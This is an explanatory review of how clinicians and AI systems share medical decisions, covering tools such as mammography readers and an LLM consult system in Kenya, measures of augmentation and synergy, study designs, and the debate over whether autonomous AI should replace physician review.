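# Clinicians and AI deciding together: the evidence, the adoption and the governance of AI assistance in medicine

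## How clinicians and AI work together, and how researchers measure it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. The clinician may be a physician, a nurse or a clinical officer (a practitioner with a three-year diploma, who often delivers primary care in Kenya and many other countries). Older systems followed rules that people wrote, such as a rule to warn the clinician when a new prescription clashes with a drug the patient already takes. Newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to learn patterns from large collections of images, records or text. They inform judgements that clinicians used to make unaided, such as whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer. In most clinics a person still makes the final decision. The quality of that decision depends on both the software's accuracy and how the clinician uses its output,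 since a clinician can reject good advice or accept bad advice.

### The tools

An image reader analyses a scan or photograph and returns a score, a label or a mark on the picture. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied one such tool, Vara MG, in the German breast screening programme (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In that programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's four mammograms, and the case goes to a consensus conference if either finds them suspicious. Vara MG labels an examination "normal" in the radiologist's viewer if its model rates the examination highly unsuspicious. If the model rates an examination highly suspicious, the radiologist first reads the images without seeing that result. If the radiologist then calls the examination unsuspicious, the viewer shows an alert with the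 region marked, which the radiologist can accept or reject. Eisemann and colleagues call this function the safety net.

Risk alerts use data from the patient's record. A sepsis alert, for instance, recalculates the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) as new vital signs and laboratory results arrive, and notifies a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more patients but causes more false alarms. Health professionals already work with systems that flag deteriorating patients, according to *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*.

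Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that answer in free text; the models behind ChatGPT are the best known. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built one into its electronic records under the name AI Consult. In the version that *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes, the clinician pressed a button and chose one of four prompts. The fullest of them returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, gaps in the history and examination, and treatment. The later version needs no button. As Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, explain, OpenAI's model GPT-4o analyses the notes as the clinical officer enters them, under instructions that refer to Kenya's treatment guidelines, and the screen shows green for no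 issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns. The clinical officer may act on the comments or disregard them. (Regulators sort such products into legal categories of their own, which do not follow these technical lines.)

### Who goes first, and who decides

Clinicians can use the same AI model at different points in their work. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave physicians a customized version of GPT-4 in two arrangements. When the AI gave the first opinion, the physician pasted in the case and saw the model's ranked diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. When it gave the second opinion, the physician first wrote down an answer and pasted it in with the case. The model then produced its own analysis and a table comparing the two, with a critique of each diagnosis, and the physician kept or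 revised the original answer. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) identifies these two arrangements, and a third in which the AI answers only on request, as the most common in clinical studies. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, use the term "simultaneous" for another arrangement, in which the clinician looks at the case and the AI's output together.

AI that checks in the background gives a second opinion without the clinician having to ask for it. The current AI Consult works this way, and so does Vara MG's safety net. A clinician may also take a green light, or the absence of an alert, as clearance.

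AI can also sort cases. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening, software assigned each examination to single or double reading and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). According to AusDoc's news report on the trial, examinations with a risk score from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two, so a person still read every image. In a Spanish trial, radiologists did not read the low-risk mammograms at all, and the software's result was final for those women (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*).

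The most independent AI systems are autonomous, meaning that their decisions take effect without a clinician approving each case. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, no physician reviews the images at the point of care, but the system only identifies patients who need a specialist, and the specialist makes the final diagnosis.

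In writing about oversight, a human is "in the loop" when they approve each decision, and "on the loop" when they supervise the system and can step in. Research has concentrated on humans in the loop. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments from medicine and other fields, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

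### Measuring the pair against each of its members

To judge such a system, researchers need to score the clinician alone, the AI alone (with no human change to its answer) and the AI-assisted clinician on comparable cases. They use these scores to calculate two differences.

- Gain over the clinician = assisted score − clinician-alone score
- Gain over the AI = assisted score − AI-alone score

Augmentation means that the clinician and AI together perform better than the clinician alone. Synergy means that they perform better than either the clinician or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues use the terms this way. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) does too, and uses "complementarity" as another word for synergy.

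Campagner and colleagues also break the scores down case by case. The clinician's own answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. In two odd patterns, the clinician and the AI agree but the final answer differs from both, and these can stay at zero here. The table gives invented figures for the other six, based on 100 patients.

| Clinician's own answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Patients | What happened |
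|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 65 | agreement |
| wrong | right | right | 12 | clinician took good advice |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 | clinician rejected good advice |
| right | wrong | right | 7 | clinician overruled an AI error |
| right | wrong | wrong | 3 | clinician took bad advice |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 5 | shared error |

The clinician alone is right for 75 patients, the AI alone for 85 and the pair for 84. The pair is right for 9 more patients than the clinician alone, because the AI's advice led to 12 good corrections and 3 harmful ones. It is right for 1 fewer than the AI alone, because the clinician caught 7 of the AI's errors but rejected 8 of its correct answers. This is augmentation, since the pair beats the clinician alone, but not synergy, which would require it to beat the AI alone as well. If the clinician had accepted good advice for two more patients,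 the pair would have scored 86 and reached synergy.

Only the 30 disagreements matter to either gain. A clinician who always knew which side was right would score 95, because no skill in using the advice could correct the 5 shared errors. If the clinician were never right where the AI was wrong, synergy would be impossible and the best policy would be to always follow the AI. Campagner and colleagues call a case where the clinician is right and the AI is wrong a "broken leg" case, after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema when an observer knows he has just broken his leg. Clinicians can go wrong in a disagreement through under-reliance, as with the 8 patients, or automation bias, as with the 3. Automation bias also includes missing a problem because the AI did not flag it.

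Real scores often have more than one dimension. For a screening test, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. An assisted clinician may improve on one and get worse on the other, so a claim of augmentation always refers to a particular measure.

Researchers disagree about how much the AI-alone score matters. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues for comparing physicians with AI to physicians without it, because the tools exist to support a human decision. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, apply a stricter test, under which a joint workflow is worth keeping only if it outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation, meaning improvement over the human alone, as the useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out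 full automation. The disagreement is largely about whether AI alone is a real option for the task. Even where it is not, the AI-alone score shows how many correct answers the clinician had on screen and did not use.

Many studies lack that score. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis (a pooling of results from many studies), only 171 of 1,955 measured effects came with a measurement of the AI alone. To combine tasks with different scales, the analysis expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The problem is worse in hospitals because, as Khosravi and Huo point out, once a tool is in use, the hospital sees only what the clinician and AI do together. Getting the missing scores requires running the same cases again, with a clinician who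 has no AI or with the AI alone, and clinicians' time is expensive.

Everett and colleagues took their clinician-alone baseline from the answers that physicians in the second-opinion group wrote before consulting the model. They based the AI-alone score on 30 of the model's initial responses from the first-opinion group, according to the trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*. The term "AI-alone" overstates the model's independence, because people had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and written up the case.

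### Study designs

A reader study tests an image reader on stored images with a recorded correct diagnosis. In the usual "multireader, multicase" design, several radiologists read the same set of images with and without AI. This measures accuracy efficiently, but the set normally contains far more disease than routine screening would, and the readers know that their decisions won't affect a patient's care. Eisemann and colleagues describe another limitation of stored images. When AI flags an old mammogram that radiologists judged normal at the time, it remains uncertain whether the woman had cancer, because she wasn't sent for further tests.

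Many reader studies use a crossover design, in which every clinician works both with and without the AI, and some start with it while others start without it. Each clinician is compared with themselves, which removes differences in skill between groups. A crossover cannot fully exclude carry-over, since a clinician may remember a case or have learned something from the AI in the first round. Researchers reduce this problem by waiting some weeks between rounds or by using a fresh set of cases.

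A vignette experiment replaces the patient with a written case. The better ones assign the AI at random, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Everett and colleagues randomized small online sessions of physicians, gave each participant up to six cases drawn from real patients, and had graders score the answers without knowing whether they came from a person or the model. Such a trial can show that the AI caused a difference in the answers, but not that the difference would persist in a clinic, where someone must first gather the information given in the vignette. Everett and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating. Physicians in their second-opinion group also looked at each case twice, which might improve an answer even without AI.

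Experiments also tend to be short. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of them overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, participants have little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. The results are therefore closer to how people perform when they first use a tool than to how they perform after a year of working with it.

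Researchers have less control when they study AI in real care. A before-and-after study compares a clinic's results before and after the tool arrived. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* of diabetic retinopathy cites one from Spain, with more than 42,000 patients, on software that helps general practitioners judge retinal photographs. The design suits a service that wants to switch everyone at once, but new staff, extra training or a change in the patients could produce the same difference. The German mammography study ran its two groups side by side, but radiologists chose, examination by examination, whether to open the AI viewer. The AI group ended up with a larger share of examinations that the software rated normal. Eisemann and colleagues reweighted the groups to correct for this and for differences between radiologists, but reweighting works only for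 recorded differences.

A cluster-randomized trial assigns groups by chance. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers, each with their own group of patients, because an officer who had the AI for only some patients would apply what they learned from it to the others. This design needs more patients, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and so each one adds less information than an independent patient would. The researchers planned for about 9,000 consultations to detect a halving of treatment failures from 2% to 1%. A trial like this can show how access to a tool affects patients in that setting, including the effect of officers who ignore it, but it cannot test synergy because no group of patients is under the AI alone.

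Trials of this kind usually report an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group (the number who had it divided by the number who did not) divided by the odds in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval around it is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect but also with every other value inside it, so it does not prove that two arrangements are equal. Researchers who want to show that a new arrangement is not appreciably worse run a non-inferiority trial and set the largest acceptable loss in advance. In the Swedish mammography trial, which randomized individual women, the limit was 20%.

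Researchers use interviews and implementation studies to learn why clinicians open a tool, override it or stop using it. Such work at Penda Health combined clinicians' accounts with usage records. These methods can explain a trial's result or indicate that clinicians won't use a tool, but they don't estimate the tool's effect on patients.

### Process and outcome

Process measures record what the clinician did, such as the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan, while outcome measures record what happened to the patient. Process measures are quicker to collect and need fewer patients, and advice affects them directly. They can also make a tool look better than it is. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel rated the quality of clinical notes, but the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into those notes, so a better note might partly reflect the model's writing.

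The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It counted patients who came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered an adverse event. It also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which are closer to measures of the care process than of patients' health. Researchers combine outcomes in this way because events such as hospitalization and death are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

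The number of cancers found in breast screening is an intermediate measure, because some of them would never have harmed the woman. The Swedish trial therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. This took two more years of follow-up, and counting deaths from breast cancer would take far longer.

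## Three views on who should make the decision

In most clinics that use AI, a person still makes the final decision, and the main US medical associations want to keep it that way. In August 2026 *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), published an article whose four authors expect AI alone to do better at several tasks than physicians, with or without AI. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* called it one of the first such arguments from respected experts in health care. Other physicians ask which arrangement helps patients in a given setting, rather than pick one rule for all of medicine. Most of these writers are American and write about physicians, but much of what they argue also applies to nurses and clinical officers.

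### The clinician decides, and AI assists

The AMA adopted its first policy on AI in 2018 and called the technology "augmented intelligence". Its board had explained the wording in a report the month before, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*. In the AMA's announcement, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld spoke of combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician". The AMA has since hardened its position. In the summer of 2026 its House of Delegates, which sets its policy, called for regulations under which physicians would lead any use of AI in health care. According to Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the delegates also opposed substituting autonomous and semiautonomous systems for physician review. The policies were aimed first at insurers that use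 software to refuse payment, but they also cover clinical care.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" the reasoning of physicians and other clinicians (quoted in Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reaches a similar conclusion but is more enthusiastic about AI. *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’* (Walker and Gorenstein, 2026) describes him as cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a "golden age" of medicine.

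Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School base their argument on what a patient's record leaves out. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarizes their commentary, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases and electronic records, but they see choosing what to do next as different because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should run. Trials and guidelines describe the populations that researchers studied, but many patients have several diseases at once, difficult circumstances at home, or goals that no trial measured. Parsons and Rodman write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine". For example, a drug that needs frequent blood tests may be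 the guideline's first choice and still be wrong for someone who cannot get to the clinic.

AI also makes errors, and AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task unaided, could harm a patient before a clinician can step in, as Vaidya (2026) notes in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. The best account of what a clinician might catch is a reader's comment under a blog post by the oncologist Vinay Prasad. The reader argues that in studies where AI does better, somebody has already gathered, checked and edited the case. Real records contain old mistakes that later notes copy, and the reader had seen one in which a patient was both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. A physician who reviews a clean test case has no such mistakes to correct, so an experiment could show that the physician adds nothing even if the physician would add a good deal in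 a clinic. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that busy clinicians check the facts when an AI has already produced a fluent answer from them.

Parsons and Rodman put most weight on accountability. A clinician who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They say this holds however accurate AI becomes, but that the clinician owns the decision only while still reasoning about it and holding a stake in the outcome. A physician who approves a long queue of AI recommendations at a glance would carry the legal risk without meeting that condition. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) recounts a related worry that Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law, raised with Wachter. Mello asked whether it is fair to sue a physician for one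 AI error after the AI has been right twenty times in a row and the physician has learned to trust it.

Finally, the supporters argue that trials that follow patients have not yet shown general medical care by AI alone to be as good as the care it would replace. They would keep the physician until trials do. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room.

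Wachter's book *A Giant Leap* builds on these premises to forecast that AI-aided physicians will be the highest tier of care and AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class", according to the summary in *JAMA*. The airline comparison gives the other side some support, because economy class still gets people to their destination, and AI-only care may be far better than none for a patient who cannot find or afford a doctor. It also implies that a patient with a free choice would pay for the physician, which holds only if the physician adds something the patient values, or at least doesn't make the care worse. Wachter also expects the physician's job to change. In KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* (2026), he and the host discussed whether the doctor of the future will be a "clinician curator" rather than a diagnostician.

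The AMA's human-in-the-loop policy calls for a physician to make the final decision, according to its *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The AMA also wants transparency and audits wherever AI is involved in decisions about care or coverage, Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports. In October 2026 it published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions, built around four questions about what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is responsible for it. Its principle reads: "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." This leaves room for an AI system to earn some authority, but a footnote quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) limits that authority to permission for a defined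 function. In November the AMA added a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, as its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains.

Almost all practising physicians agree with their associations. In a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, 99% said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none said that AI should manage routine decisions without oversight, according to EMARKETER. The survey is good evidence of what hospitals will find easy to introduce but poor evidence of which arrangement is safest, because the respondents, like the AMA, have an interest in keeping autonomous AI from displacing physicians.

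Some who hold this view accept that the machines are accurate. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), which argues for AI "teammates" rather than AI doctors, cites a chest X-ray system with 99.9% sensitivity and a melanoma system that outperforms the average pathologist.

### AI alone, for some cognitive tasks

The *JAMA* article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), is by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy, and Baker-Butler, a research fellow, are both at the University of Pennsylvania. The other two have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, whose models supply some of the article's evidence.

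Emanuel and colleagues reviewed research on AI in medicine published since January 2024. They conclude that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at five tasks, which they call cognitive because the tasks consist of gathering information and reasoning about it. The table lists each task with a result they cite, as Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) report it. A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

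| Task | AI | Physicians | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting medically relevant information | 97% favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Establishing a differential diagnosis | right diagnosis ranked first in 60% | 15.9% | 377 complex cases for the AI, 302 of them for 20 physicians |
| Specifying diagnostic testing | about four times as many correct diagnoses, at 19.1% lower cost per case | worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet | 56 difficult cases |
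| Prescribing treatment in line with guidelines | appropriate in 90% | 37% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Managing chronic diseases | best insulin dose reached in a median of 15 days | more than 56 days | patients with type 2 diabetes |

Only the insulin trial in the table followed real patients through treatment, and it covered only dose adjustment. The simulated consultations used actors. The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also acknowledge that physicians matched or beat AI in a few studies since 2024, for instance in diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder, and that LLMs behaved unpredictably in tests where researchers deliberately tried to make them fail.

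The most provocative premise in the article by Emanuel and colleagues is that a good physician and a good AI together do no better than the AI alone. If they did do better together, the AI's superiority would not by itself be a reason to remove the physician. Emanuel and colleagues cite the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a human tended to lower performance when the AI alone outperformed the human alone. They attribute this to algorithm aversion and deskilling. They say algorithm aversion appears in about 75% of the studies that looked for it and is strongest among highly trained experts. Deskilling contributes because physicians who have lost practice at a task are poor judges of a machine that performs it.

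Emanuel explained the logic to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, with an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A physician who corrects such a system has very few errors to find and a great many right answers to spoil. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the clinician corrects a share *c* of those errors, and the clinician replaces a share *f* of the AI's right answers with wrong ones. Then:

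- Accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the AI alone = (*e* × *c*) − ((1 − *e*) × *f*)

In the previous section's invented example of 100 patients, the clinician corrected 7 of the AI's 15 errors but changed 8 of its 85 right answers to wrong ones, so the pair got one fewer patient right than the AI alone. If the AI were right 99.9% of the time, as in Emanuel's figure, even a clinician who corrected every error would do net harm by changing more than about one right answer in a thousand, and few people would make that mistake so rarely.

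The arithmetic is correct, but it counts all errors as equal. A physician who replaces ten good prescriptions with slightly worse ones and stops one fatal overdose has lowered the accuracy score but probably helped the patients. The values of *c* and *f* can also change. If a hospital told its physicians to step in only for certain kinds of case, or only when they know something that the AI does not, *f* would fall. The premise is therefore a claim about how clinicians behave with their current tools and instructions, and a redesign could make it false.

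The third premise is that the gap will grow, because AI is improving quickly while physicians' skills stand still or decline. The example given is chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of human and computer. The commenter on Prasad's blog has a good reply to such comparisons: a chess program sees the whole board and can check whether a move is legal, whereas a clinic is not given a complete and accurate account of the patient. Chess does show that a human partner's contribution can disappear as the machine improves, but it is weaker evidence of how soon that would happen in a job where much of the work is finding out what is true.

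The authors open by saying that AI-alone care "is likely to be better" in cognitive functions, but they defend a narrower forecast, that superior autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. They exclude surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures. They also treat radiology as an exception that works best with a human and AI together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. A later article by Emanuel and Baker-Butler makes the narrower claim in its title, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026).

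Their handling of older studies is open to question. According to epocrates, they dismissed a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, on the ground that 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Setting aside older models is fair in a forecast for 2030, but the article itself relies on GPT-4, o1-preview and o3, which newer models have also replaced. Better models strengthen the first premise, that AI alone can beat physicians. They don't show whether physicians now use AI advice better or worse than they used GPT-4's, so the evidence for the second premise is becoming outdated without getting stronger.

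The authors want health systems and lawmakers to prepare now. Emanuel told Southwick that wide use still requires rules on when an AI system may treat people, a settled answer on who is liable for its mistakes, and a way to pay for it. Medical schools would have to teach less of what AI does better and more about dealing with people. Emanuel would still keep some doctors who can work without AI, since a power cut or a cyberattack could take the systems down. That is hard to reconcile with the third premise, because if physicians lose skills by working with AI, a hospital would have to keep some of them in practice at tasks it had otherwise handed over.

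### The replies to the *JAMA* article

In a *Wired* interview reported in IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news story, Whyte objected that some of the studies used as evidence were simulations rather than blinded experiments and that some contradicted the authors' own conclusion. Whyte also cited research in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Emanuel answered that the article is a prediction about four years ahead, and asked whether anyone doubts that AI will be far more advanced than doctors by then. That answer defends the forecast, but a claim about 2030 cannot justify taking physicians out of the loop in 2026.

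The cardiologist Eric Topol made the same complaint more briefly, saying that without studies in real-world medicine the argument "remains unproven". The authors largely agree. Emanuel told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics, and he blamed the shortage on a lack of rules about regulation, liability and payment. His explanation is plausible, because if the law requires a physician to approve each decision, nobody can easily run a trial in which no physician does, and the lack of such a trial then becomes a reason to keep the law. Emanuel also wants better figures on how often physicians misdiagnose, since an AI's error rate means little without them.

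Other critics criticised the authors themselves. In *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS, on healthcare, AI, ethics*, Sharma, a primary care physician who works for a UCSF centre on diagnosis, wondered whether the authors' financial stake was "the strongest possible conflict of interest", and warned that the equitable choice in health care is seldom the lucrative one. Prasad replied that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and would welcome a rebuttal to each one from someone without a conflict of interest. The Khoslas' interests are a reason to check which studies the article left out, but they don't affect whether the studies it cites are right.

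Prasad finds the thesis plausible but considers the quarrel over the future rather pointless, because it doesn't help doctors decide what to do in clinic tomorrow. Prasad makes a more useful point about the human touch. By Prasad's rough guess, an oncologist might spend 5% of the week on long conversations about the end of life, and a nurse or palliative care doctor could hold many of them. AI plus a kind local nurse who visits at home might suit patients better than a trip to a specialist's cold office. The nurse would provide the comfort while the software made the decision. Many defenders of the physician's role treat comforting and deciding as one job, but even if patients want a human being with them, it doesn't follow that this person should choose the drug.

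Wachter's reply led to the most substantial exchange. It conceded that AI will often beat humans when it gets "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But patients usually don't know which parts of their story matter, so someone has to draw the story out. Wachter cited an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosing cases when laypeople described them than when researchers gave it the written vignettes. Wachter also compared the physician to a doorman whose employer installs an automatic door and may only then discover how much else the doorman did.

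Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in an essay, which Wachter (2026) published in full in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They reject the Oxford study because its participants were describing somebody else's illness from a script. A participant might read "the worst headache of my life" and type "a bad headache", which a person in that much pain would not do. They prefer the simulated consultations in the table, and a study of 461 real visits in which an AI interviewed the patient in an online chat. In that study, the physicians' treatment recommendations were worse than the AI's, even though the physicians saw the patient and had access to the AI's advice. The objection about scripts is reasonable, but it also applies to the simulated consultations, in which actors presented somebody else's illness. The study of real visits is a better answer to Wachter, though it compared recommendations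 rather than what happened to the patients afterwards.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply to the doorman comparison that keeping a doorman causes no deaths, whereas physicians misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. They liken the physician in the loop to a human driver with automatic safety features, who they say would still kill 70% more people than a driverless Waymo taxi. The analogy assumes that AI is safer without the physician, which is the point in dispute. Waymo has a record of crashes on public roads, but medicine has no comparable record for AI that treats patients alone.

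The two sides ended up closer than the headlines suggested. Wachter now agrees with the authors that AI will learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, a skill that many physicians had thought would remain human. He still disagrees with them about how much of medicine lies outside diagnosis and the choice of treatment, and whether patients will continue to value that part.

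### Judge each arrangement by what happens to patients

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replied to the *JAMA* article by drawing on quality improvement, the decades-old effort to make hospitals measure their care and do it better. The field uses a scheme by Avedis Donabedian, who added structures, such as staff and equipment, to processes and outcomes as things to measure. The aim was to find the processes that go with good outcomes, then measure and improve them. Some process measures predicted outcomes well, but health systems widely adopted others on weak evidence. The measures also often missed things that patients and clinicians care about, such as trust, communication and unintended harm.

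Ranji argues that research on AI is about to repeat this history. The *JAMA* authors' evidence measures processes: taking a patient's history, picking a test, naming a diagnosis and following a guideline. Much of it comes from simulated patients. Improving these processes does not necessarily make patients better off. In Ranji's example, the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. A more accurate diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment, the new treatment works better, and the patient can get it and takes it.

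The example is weaker evidence against the *JAMA* article than Ranji suggests. Emanuel and colleagues could reply that they would expect a null result with a human in the loop, and that the trial did not test AI alone. Ranji's general point still holds, and it applies to the AMA as well. A physician's review is also a process that hospitals can document, and no one should assume that it protects patients merely because it sounds as if it should.

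Ranji wants real-world studies that compare AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together on clinical outcomes, patients' experience, safety and unintended consequences. The commenter on Prasad's blog wants every study to state where its cases came from, who assembled them, and whether a person or the model established the facts, and then wants AI tested on charts as they really are. Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, wants legislators considering any bill to license clinical AI to ask what evidence would earn the licence, and whether it is an independent, published measurement on patients like those who will use the service. The AMA's October framework also belongs partly to this view, since it refers to authority earned through evidence.

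On this view, who should decide can vary from one job to another. A health service could let software alone clear low-risk mammograms, as the Spanish screening trial did, have radiologists read the rest with AI, and leave the choice of cancer treatment to an oncologist and the patient. It could also use AI alone in a district that has no physician but not in a city that has plenty. Wachter's term "economy class" seems to fit less well in the district, where the realistic alternative to AI is no physician at all.

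A trial that measures patient outcomes can take years and thousands of patients, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results appear. Hospitals cannot run one for every tool and every update, so in practice they will have to apply results from one model or clinic to another, and people will disagree about how far those results carry over. Requiring such a trial also puts the burden of proof on AI. Clinicians never had to pass one to do their present work, and if AI has to show better outcomes before anyone may use it alone, the existing arrangement will continue wherever nobody has the money to run the study.

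### Where the three views part

Part of the dispute is about values. Someone who believes with Parsons and Rodman that a person must own each decision will not give that up because of a higher accuracy score, although even they need it to be true that clinicians still reason about the decisions they sign. The rest turns on questions of fact:

- **Does an AI-assisted clinician do better or worse than the AI alone, and at which tasks?** The *JAMA* authors need the answer to be "worse" for their five tasks, and they already accept that it is "better" in radiology.
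- **When the clinician and the AI disagree, how often does the right answer win?** The AMA's safeguard works only if clinicians catch dangerous errors without throwing away much good advice.
- **Can a different order of work, or better explanations and warnings, change that?** If so, the harm that Emanuel and colleagues attribute to human oversight is a fault in the design, and hospitals could fix it without removing the clinician.
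- **Do gains on prepared cases survive contact with real patients and real records, and do they improve health?** Ranji and Whyte doubt that anyone has shown this, and the *JAMA* authors expect that trials will.
- **Does working with AI wear away the skill needed to check it?** For the *JAMA* authors, deskilling is a reason to expect the gap to widen. For the AMA it would be a worse problem, since its whole arrangement depends on a reviewer who could have done the job unaided.
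- **Will clinicians use the tools at all?** Advice that nobody opens cannot help a patient, however well the pair performs in an experiment.

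## Does a clinician with AI do better than either alone?

Suppose a clinician and an AI system separately diagnose the same 100 patients, and both are right for 70, only the AI for 15, only the clinician for 5 and neither for 10. The clinician alone is right for 75 patients and the AI alone for 85. If the clinician saw the AI's answers and always knew which answer to believe, the pair would be right for 90, because both answers are wrong for the other 10.

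No clinician chooses that well. Suppose the clinician adopts the AI's correct answer for 40% of the 15 patients whom only the AI got right, which gains 6 right answers. The clinician also drops a correct answer for the AI's wrong one for 20% of the 5 patients whom only the clinician got right, which loses 1. The pair then scores 75 + 6 − 1 = 80. That is 5 more than the clinician alone but 5 fewer than the AI alone, so this is augmentation without synergy.

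To work out what synergy requires, let *a* be the share of needed advice that the clinician adopts, and *m* the share of their own correct answers that the clinician abandons because of bad advice.

- Score of the pair = 70 + (15 × *a*) + (5 × (1 − *m*))

With *m* at 20%, the score is 74 + 15*a*, which exceeds the AI's 85 only when *a* is above 11/15, or about 73%. Even a clinician whom the AI never misled would have to adopt more than two-thirds of its good advice to beat it. The threshold is high because only the AI is right for 15 patients, while only the clinician is right for 5. The table keeps *a* at 40% and *m* at 20%, and changes only how those 20 patients are divided between the two.

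| Only the AI right | Only the clinician right | Clinician alone | AI alone | Pair | Adoption rate that synergy requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 72 | 88 | 78.8 | above 91% |
| 15 | 5 | 75 | 85 | 80 | above 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 82 | above 20% |
| 5 | 15 | 85 | 75 | 84 | above 60% |

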